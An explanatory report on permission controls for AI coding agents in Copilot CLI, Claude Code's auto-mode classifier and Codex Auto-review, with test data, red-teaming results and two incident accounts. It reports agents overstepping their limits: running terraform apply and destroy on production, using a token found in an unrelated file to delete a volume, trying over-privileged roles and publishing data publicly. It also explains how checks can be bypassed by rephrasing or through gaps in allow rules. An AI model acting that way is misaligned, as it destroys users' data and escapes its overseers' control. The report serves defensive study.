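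Naming the target in the rule helps a little. If patterns work for kubectl, `shell(kubectl --context=staging get:*)` allows only commands that begin by naming the staging context. But it would also allow `kubectl --context=staging get pods --context=production`, which selects the production context because kubectl uses the last value. The name "staging" is also just a label in a file on the laptop, and that label could point to any cluster. Terraform rules can't name the target this way because `plan` and `apply` have no option that names the workspace.

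A hook, which is a program that Copilot CLI runs at a fixed point in a session, can check a command's actual target. A `preToolUse` hook can allow, deny or modify a tool call before it runs. A team could write one that runs `kubectl config current-context` and denies the call unless the output is `staging`.

That would catch the forgotten switch, but it would miss a single line that changes the context and then deletes something, unless the hook also examined the command. GitHub also documented in April 2026 that Copilot CLI skipped a hook that crashed or timed out, rather than blocking the command. Credentials that work only in staging avoid the problem, because production would reject the command regardless of its text or the active context.

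### Sandboxes and administrator controls

Copilot CLI can use a local sandbox, which confines most commands on the developer's machine, or a cloud sandbox, which runs the whole session on a remote machine. GitHub released both in public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

Local sandboxing appears to have become generally available by early October. The NuGet page *copilot_here 2026.10.8.1*, for a third-party package that also isolated Copilot CLI, describes it that way. GitHub's documentation indirectly suggests the same, since *About cloud and local sandboxes* labelled both kinds as a preview in June, but *Using local sandboxing* had no such label in late November. This evidence is less clear than a release announcement, and cloud sandboxes may still be in preview.

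Users turn on the local sandbox with `/sandbox enable`, and it stays on for future sessions. Commands can write to the working directory, temporary folders, the repository's Git data and some caches. They can read selected system and tool folders, but not the whole home directory. By default, they have outbound internet access but cannot access the local network. Developers can enter `/sandbox policy terraform plan` to see the restrictions on `terraform plan` without running it.

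If the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can ask to run it again with broader access. These requests are on by default. A command that the user allows to run outside the sandbox has access to the real values of any secrets in its environment. The user can also respond by turning off the sandbox for the rest of the session, if company policy permits it.

Administrators can enforce sandbox settings through Microsoft Intune and similar systems for managing employees' computers. If a policy requires the sandbox but permits bypass, a developer can still turn the sandbox off for one session, so an administrator who wants it always on must also forbid bypass. In September, GitHub's *Enterprise managed sandbox in Copilot for JetBrains* (2026) announced central control of the sandbox in JetBrains code editors, separate from the terminal tool.

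Another setting, `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`, blocks the allow-all options. A policy installed on the device keeps the setting in force even if the developer switches accounts. But GitHub's list of blocked options doesn't include `--allow-tool=shell`, which allows every shell command without a prompt. An administrator who relies on this setting should test whether that option still works.

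Copilot CLI can also hide some credentials from sandboxed commands. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy that forwards its network requests replaces the placeholder with the real credential only for approved HTTPS addresses. This works for Git and `gh`, and for tokens sent in the header of a web request. It doesn't work for tools that use a credential to sign requests, as `aws` normally does, and it may fail for tools that identify themselves with a client certificate, as `kubectl` often does. It also doesn't hide secrets in credential files. So a developer who wants an agent to work on AWS from inside the sandbox will usually have to give it a usable AWS credential.

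With that credential, the sandbox no longer limits what the agent can do to the AWS account, because `terraform destroy` may need only the files and network addresses that `terraform plan` uses. A cloud sandbox keeps the agent away from the laptop's other files and logins, but the agent can still run `terraform destroy` there if someone supplies an AWS credential for the task.

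## Claude Code: from human approval to an automatic check

A text-matching rule can't determine which cluster a `kubectl delete` command will affect. Claude Code used to leave most such judgements to the user. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), Claude Code's default in March 2026 was to ask the user to approve each file write and shell command. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes those decisions by comparing each proposed action with what the user asked for.

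### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. It was first available on Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry could opt in by setting an environment variable. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports that version 2.1.207 removed that requirement in July.

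On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and users of the API or a cloud platform still had to choose it, which gave administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283, except in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Developers who had already set a different starting mode generally keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

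On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. However, the documentation already includes Enterprise terminal sessions in the new default, so the announcement probably concerns Anthropic's other apps. The status bar of a new session shows which mode is active.

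### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and in August that they accepted 97 percent. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

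Anthropic contrasts this with plans, the written proposals that Claude can present before it starts editing. Users reject 39 percent of plans. But people can reject a plan because they would have designed the change differently, and few have that reason to reject a command that runs the tests.

In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permit almost as much because a Python script can start any other program. It doesn't say whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. At some point, 62 percent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these developers, and for those who started the quarter of sessions that began in bypass mode, the realistic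 alternative to auto mode was often no check at all.

Fewer interruptions also make the product more useful, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want this change. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though early adopters may already have been more productive.

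### Which actions the classifier reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review, as do commands that match the user's own allow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
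- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of subagents.

The current documentation adds exceptions. Read-only commands skip the classifier, and edits to some sensitive project files, such as Git's own data, go through it.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as `Bash(*)` and `Bash(python*)`, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that these can still let a destructive argument through. The documented list of suspended rules doesn't include `Bash(kubectl *)`, so if a developer added that rule to stop the prompts, `kubectl delete` may run unreviewed in auto mode. Setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to `true` suspends every shell allow rule while auto mode is on.

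The classifier also checks each task when the main agent delegates it to a subagent, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look as if the user had requested it.

### How the classifier reaches a decision

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer, yes or no. The action runs if the filter allows it; otherwise, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, which saves Anthropic the cost of the slower reasoning. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, even if the coding agent uses another model.

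The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the output of its commands. Anthropic gives two main reasons:

- An agent that wants to run a command can produce a persuasive argument for it, for example that the user implicitly approved it earlier.
- Hostile text usually arrives in tool output, so removing the output keeps it away from the classifier. A separate check scans the output for planted instructions and warns the main agent about them.

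Anthropic also tested giving the classifier different inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when the explanations and outputs were included. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The classifier now also receives the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions.

Removing command output makes Terraform commands harder to review. In the staging repair, the classifier would receive `terraform apply fix.tfplan` but not the output of `terraform plan`, which showed that nothing would be destroyed. Anthropic's default rules block applying a plan that destroys resources, but the documentation doesn't explain how the classifier recognises such a plan without the output. A team can add a hook that runs after `terraform plan` and puts the number of resources to destroy in a field the classifier reads. In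 many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the review as part of the ordinary model request. The documentation describes the removal of output only for requests that Claude Code itself sends, so the review on the servers may receive more information.

Besides `terraform destroy`, the default list of blocked actions covers much of what can go wrong in a cloud account:

- production deployments and database migrations
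- mass deletion of cloud storage
- grants of access permissions
- changes to DNS records, which direct a domain's traffic
- removal of nodes, the machines in a cluster
- commands whose `--all` option catches other people's jobs
- a search through credential stores for usable tokens
- deletion of a database, or anything else that holds data, if Claude didn't create it in the session and the user didn't name it

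The user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history, so the user has to ask for it with a request like "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". A request can't lift the stricter blocks, such as the one on sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. For those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

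By this standard, "the staging API keeps crashing, fix it" doesn't specifically authorise a change to the firewall around a database. But the classifier might allow the change if it treats the staging firewall as an ordinary part of the project. The rule against modifying shared infrastructure can be read either way.

The classifier also has to identify production systems. By default, it treats any host or namespace with `prod` or `production` in its name as sensitive, a test that would miss a live cluster called `customers-eu`. Companies can describe their infrastructure in ordinary prose in the `autoMode.environment` setting, including which Terraform resources nobody may change without an explicit request. Developers can also set limits in the conversation. A message such as "wait until I review before deploying" makes the classifier block deployments, but only until the message is lost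 when a long session is summarized. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### What happens after a block

The harness tells the agent why the action was refused and instructs it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

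The limit of three still allows an agent three attempts. If the classifier missed 17 percent of harmful attempts, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of three got through would be 1 − 0.83^3, or about 43 percent. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but an agent that rephrases its command each time may come closer to 43 percent.

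Scripts can start Claude Code with `claude -p`, which runs a task without an interactive session. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on repeated blocks, because nobody was there to answer a prompt. Anthropic has since changed this so that Claude keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. Since version 2.1.302, these runs also start in manual mode, in which Claude Code denies every call that would need approval unless a rule or another program approves it. An unattended run therefore uses the classifier only if someone selects auto mode.

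### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before release:

| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

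In a session with 200 harmless calls, the fast filter alone would block about 17, and the complete classifier about one. But the complete classifier misses more of the dangerous actions in both sets.

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to accidents because it comes from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

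In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who use bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully.

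An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks in which the goal was clear but the target, the blast radius or the risk was not, and judged 253 state-changing actions. By their count, auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8 percent of the 253 actions were outside the classifier's scope.

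The two results don't contradict each other. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their 81 percent doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. But developers write requests like "fix it", and agents often have to guess what such requests cover. For those sessions, 17 percent may be too low. Both tests date from the spring, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules.

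### People and the classifier on the same commands

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

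| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked and 5 percent of those it allowed, so a person who approves prompts this way would add little as a second check.

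Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. This drop is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97 percent approval rate, because a careful reader should have refused every command in the comparison.

The result may not carry over to an engineer working on a live system. The testers had no customers to lose and were not working on a codebase they had built. They also knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. An engineer who recognises the name of the production database has a reason to stop that the testers lacked. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which presumably made them easier for the classifier to catch than a `terraform apply` that looks routine.

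Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that permit use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. For auto mode, the figure was 2.4 percent.

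Because flagged sessions are not a random sample, the comparison depends on how often each mode gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates.

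Users also choose the mode according to the task. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure with Terraform or AWS. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work where mistakes are serious, and the gap between 6.3 and 2.4 percent makes auto mode look safer than it is.

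### Outside tests and Codex's Auto-review

Anthropic paid two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied.

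These rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms the method but gives no figures. It lists four open questions for developers of such checks. One is what it means for a user to authorise an action, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March involved this question.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, however. If each scenario counts only once, the true success rate is below about 4 percent with 95 percent confidence, compared with about 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent.

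The test also provides little evidence about auto mode's classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. In bypass mode, which has no check, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

The comparison in that test was Codex's Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the mode as a separate agent that decides on these approvals in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the restrictions stay the same and only the reviewer changes. In OpenAI's documentation from May, the user was still the default reviewer.

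The two products therefore send different actions to review. Claude Code selects them by the kind of action, with the sandbox as a separate option, while Codex selects those that need to leave the sandbox. `terraform apply` needs the network, so it should reach Codex's reviewer if the sandbox blocks network access. If the user has given sandboxed commands network access, it may not reach that reviewer. Claude Code's classifier would still review it, unless an allow rule covers it.

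According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives. That figure doesn't show how many of the requests were dangerous, and neither does the 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code's users.

In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and 19.03 percent with Full Access, the Codex mode that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks, which is a larger measured effect than auto mode had, but attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code overall. Anthropic commissioned the test, the attacks came through a web browser that Trajectory Labs connected to both products, and OpenAI released a new version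 of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

Willison (2026) wrote in August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that, later that month, the researcher Rehberger published attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs. These samples are too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that the zero rate from July doesn't hold for every attack.

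In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), Willison had already objected that AI-based protection is unpredictable by nature. He said he had much more trust in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Developers can use both kinds of protection in Claude Code. In auto mode, a sandboxed command has no network access until Claude names the hosts it needs and the classifier approves them for that one command.

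### Near-misses at Anthropic and the advice on production

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its own agents misbehaved. Before auto mode, Claude had deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempted migrations against a production database. In an example adapted from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

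In August, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In the largest, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. After each action was stopped, Claude found a safer way or asked the user.

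Two of these three cases involved cloud infrastructure, so the classifier can catch serious mistakes there. The cases don't show how often it does, because Anthropic chose successes and published no count of similar actions that got through. Anthropic also didn't break down any of its test results by type of command, so even with a block rate of 89 percent, the rate for `terraform apply` could be much lower or much higher.

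Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Sessions now start in auto mode, so developers have to set up this review themselves. They can switch to manual mode for the whole task, as Kunsman does in effect, or write an ask rule, which forces a permission prompt for certain commands even in auto mode. For example, the rule `Bash(terraform apply *)` makes Claude Code prompt the user before applying Terraform changes, while the classifier still handles other commands. As in Copilot CLI, such a rule can miss a command that is worded differently. A hook that inspects the full command could catch it.

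Such a prompt helps only if the person reads the plan before answering. Even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts, the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

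## DataTalks.Club: production destroyed through Terraform

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev watched Claude Code run `terraform destroy`, thought the step was sensible and let it finish. The command deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, the community he founded, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Those courses cover Terraform, which Grigorev knows well.

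Grigorev has described the evening twice. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* appeared within about a week, and *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is a later interview by Rootly, a company that makes software for handling outages. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ in some details. Neither includes the full transcript, so some of what follows about the information the agent had is inference.

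### A second site on the same infrastructure

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, from GitHub's static page hosting to AWS. He decided to add the site to the Terraform files he already had for the course platform. Both sites could then share a private network and a bastion host, the machine through which administrators enter that network. He estimated this would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

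Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate, which suggests it had some information about the existing system from the start. Grigorev overruled it, assuming that the new site would need only a few additions to a setup he could easily change. A reviewer of this decision would have seen that a mistake in the new site's Terraform commands could now damage the course platform.

### A hundred new resources

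At about 10 pm, Claude ran `terraform plan` on Grigorev's new laptop. The plan listed about a hundred resources to create, but he had expected five or six. He thought he kept the Terraform state in S3, AWS's file storage, but it was in a file on his old computer. With no state on the new laptop, Terraform planned to build everything again.

Claude was running in bypass mode and started `terraform apply` while Grigorev was still puzzling over the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. Claude answered that Terraform was operating as if nothing existed. By then, the command had created some duplicates of the production resources.

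The plan conflicted with what Claude had been told about the shared infrastructure. Listing the account's networks with the `aws` program would have shown that the course platform still existed. A reviewer of the plan would have seen many additions and no deletions, which looks safe apart from the number of additions. Grigorev noticed the number, but the agent did not have to wait for him.

### The cleanup and the archive

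Grigorev then asked Claude to use the `aws` program to identify the new resources and delete only those. He later told Rootly that he had also instructed it to leave production alone and show him the list first, but his earlier account doesn't include that instruction. In the earlier account, Claude reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. A reviewer would have needed the list, with each resource's identifier, to check that claim.

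Meanwhile, Grigorev packed the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, into an archive and copied it to the new laptop. He thought the cleanup had finished. He told Claude about the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old record.

Claude unpacked the archive into the folder it was working in, and the production state file replaced the one that listed the duplicates. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude had issued the unpacking command, so the command was presumably in its prompt, but it may not have connected the new file with the next Terraform command. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary unpacking command that changed nothing in the cloud. To recognise the danger, the reviewer would have needed to know that the archive contained a state file and that the cleanup was still going on.

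### The destroy command

Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one by one. In Grigorev's first account, Claude said it would use `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. In the interview, he said Claude had asked whether to use it. The accounts therefore differ on whether Grigorev agreed to the command or merely failed to object, but in both he believed it would delete only duplicates.

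The command ran at about 11 pm with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for confirmation. It deleted the database, the network, the load balancers, the bastion host and the cluster that ran the platform's containers. When the course platform stopped loading, Grigorev asked Claude where the database was, and Claude told him it was gone.

HashiCorp, the company that develops Terraform, explains in *terraform destroy command* that `terraform plan -destroy` lists the planned deletions without carrying them out. Even that list might have looked plausible. The duplicates came from the same Terraform files as the production resources, so many entries would have had the same names. A careful reviewer could have compared the identifiers, or noticed resources that the interrupted run had never duplicated.

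A permission prompt showing only `terraform destroy` would probably not have helped, because Grigorev saw the command and approved of it. Auto mode, which Anthropic released a month later, might have stopped Claude, though a reply such as "yes, destroy it" could have lifted the block.

### Why the command matched the state but not the request

According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, Terraform keeps its state in a file in the working folder by default, so replacing that file changes what the same command will delete.

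In a simplified example, the configuration contains one network and one database, which exist in production as `vpc-old` and `courses-db`. An interrupted `terraform apply` creates a second network, `vpc-new`, but stops before it creates a second database.

| Moment | Contents of the state file | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interrupted run | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted run | network = `vpc-new` | `vpc-new` |
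| After unpacking the archive | network = `vpc-old`, database = `courses-db` | `vpc-old` and `courses-db` |

The user wants to delete `vpc-new`. In the last row, Terraform correctly deletes everything its state lists, which is what the user wanted to keep. It leaves `vpc-new` running because the restored state has no record of it. Claude's argument that Terraform should delete what Terraform had created was sound for the second row but no longer applied after the swap.

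*Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, calls the restored state file "outdated". The file was older than the one it replaced, but it still described the production infrastructure accurately enough for Terraform to delete that infrastructure.

A state file that really is out of date misleads an agent in a different way. If someone created a database after the file was last copied, the plan will propose creating it again. HashiCorp's *State* says that Terraform refreshes the state before any operation, but this refresh only updates the objects already listed and doesn't search the account for others. An agent therefore has to query the cloud provider as well as read Terraform's output to tell whether a resource doesn't exist or is just missing from the state file.

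### Recovery in about a day

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am. The event log listed that night's backup, but the backup had disappeared. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups by default, but manual snapshots remain.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his AWS costs and promised a reply within an hour for production incidents. Support replied in about 40 minutes. It confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but found one snapshot that he couldn't see. A call followed, and the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the other infrastructure with Terraform.

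About 24 hours after the deletion, the snapshot appeared in Grigorev's account and he restored the database from it. He counted 1,943,200 rows in the restored `courses_answer` table. The platform had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and Grigorev says AWS restored everything. He doesn't give the snapshot's time. If it was the 2 am backup, it would have lacked anything students submitted later that day.

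In the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a commenter who said they had worked at AWS for many years suspected that support had merely found a final snapshot. AWS makes one when it deletes a database, unless the request specifies otherwise. But Grigorev would normally have been able to see such a snapshot, and support told him the request was to delete everything.

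AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* offers a simpler explanation. It tells customers who accidentally delete a database to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. AWS doesn't guarantee recovery, and the commenter said it almost never succeeded in their experience. Without a recovery, Grigorev expected to lose the records of older courses permanently. He was already working out how to rebuild the records for the course in progress.

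### Causes and countermeasures

Several conditions had to coincide, and Grigorev changed something about each:

| Cause | Its part in the accident | Grigorev's change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude could run Terraform without approval | Nobody had to read a plan before the agent acted on it | Agents no longer run Terraform commands; he reviews every plan and runs the commands himself |
| The state was on one computer | The new laptop had no state, and moving the file by hand led to the swap | He moved the state to S3 |
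| Two sites shared one configuration | A cleanup for the new site could delete the course platform | The new site has its own Terraform project |
| The database had no deletion protection | One command could delete it | He turned on protection in both AWS and Terraform |
| The automated snapshots depended on the database | Recovery depended on AWS support | He keeps separate backups and tests restoring them every day |

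Following Claude's original advice would probably have prevented the accident. A new Terraform project is supposed to start with an empty state, so there would have been no duplicates to clean up and no reason to fetch the old file.

Moving the state to S3 addresses both the missing file and the swap. Every computer now uses the same state, and Terraform would not normally use a local state file that an agent unpacked into the folder.

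According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, the `prevent_destroy` setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the protected resource, so the command of 26 February would have stopped with an error. But the setting works only while it remains in the configuration, and an agent that can edit the files can remove it. AWS's deletion protection applies to the database whichever tool sends the request, though it wouldn't have saved the network or the load balancers. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in its web console, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform. He acknowledges that someone can still switch off either protection from the command line, but doing so takes a deliberate extra step.

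His new backup routine also tests whether the backups work. At about 3 am, an automated job builds a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second job runs a simple query to check that the data is readable, then stops the database to save money. This leaves a recent copy ready to start if production fails. Another copy goes to S3, which keeps earlier versions of deleted files.

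Grigorev told Rootly that the development and production versions of the course platform had shared one Terraform state, so a single command could delete both. He would use separate AWS accounts if he had a team for each service, but considers this too much work for one person. The new site therefore still uses the same AWS account as the course platform, and a login with broad enough permissions could reach the databases of both. He accepts this risk because he now trusts his backups.

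### How other reports tell it

Several reports differ from Grigorev's account of who did what, or why. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* says that Claude ran the destroy command to prepare for a correct setup and that it wiped both sites. Grigorev says the purpose was to remove duplicates, and he reports losing only the course platform. *Claude Code vernichtet produktive Daten aus zweieinhalb Jahren*, in the Swiss trade magazine IT Magazine, says he had moved to a new server, but he actually had a new laptop. It also leaves out that the state file was replaced, so in its version the agent seems simply to have chosen a command that was too broad.

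*AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (OECD, 2026), an incident summary the OECD labels as AI-generated, reports that Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data but doesn't mention the recovery. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) mentions the recovery but describes the deleted system as the live environment of the new website Grigorev was updating.

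Financial Express' *Prompt like a 6-year-old* says Grigorev's instructions led Claude to run the command. It quotes Varunram Ganesh, founder of Lapis, who mocked him for telling Claude to destroy something and then being surprised. Grigorev says he asked the agent to delete only duplicates, then accepted the command when the agent suggested it.

Grigorev blames himself for the incident, not Claude. But he told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. In this case, he didn't know that the agent had replaced the state file.

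## PocketOS: a production volume deleted with a token found in a file

Grigorev had given Claude Code access to AWS for the job it was doing. Two months later, on Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database with a credential that nobody had given it for its task. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its data on Railway, a cloud platform for developers who don't want to set up servers themselves.

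### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it came across a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the storage that holds a service's data.

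For that it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API. In shortened form, the command was:

```shell
curl -X POST <address of Railway's API> \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer <token>" \
  -d '{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: ...) }"}'
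```

`curl` is a general-purpose program for sending web requests, and `volumeDelete` is the name of the operation. Nine seconds later, the production database and every backup PocketOS could see on that volume were gone.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. PocketOS then restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Businesses that had signed up with PocketOS since the backup were missing from its database, although the payment provider was still billing them.

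More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday, he announced that the data had been recovered. Crane and Cooper both said that Railway restored it within 30 minutes after they got in touch (Good Morning America, 2026). Most of the two-day wait therefore seems to have been spent trying to reach someone who could authorise or carry out the recovery.

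Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Neither gives a count of the restored records, though Grigorev gave one for his database.

Many reports appeared before the recovery. Jacobs wrote that the data from the most recent months was permanently lost, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover it. In November 2026, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still listed significant data loss and left out the recovery. It also mentions a 30-hour outage, as does Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and his customers were already working again with the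 old data by then.

### From the project files to the production account

The agent had a staging task and ended up with control of production. Four conditions made this possible:

- It could read files that had nothing to do with the task.
- One of them contained a token in readable form, which worked for anyone who had it.
- It could run `curl` with access to the internet.
- Railway accepted the token for any operation in Crane's account, not only for changes to domains.

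None of these is unusual on a developer's laptop. Jacobs says PocketOS allowed Cursor to operate with production-level access. The laptop did make that access possible, but by Crane's account nobody had decided to give it to the agent.

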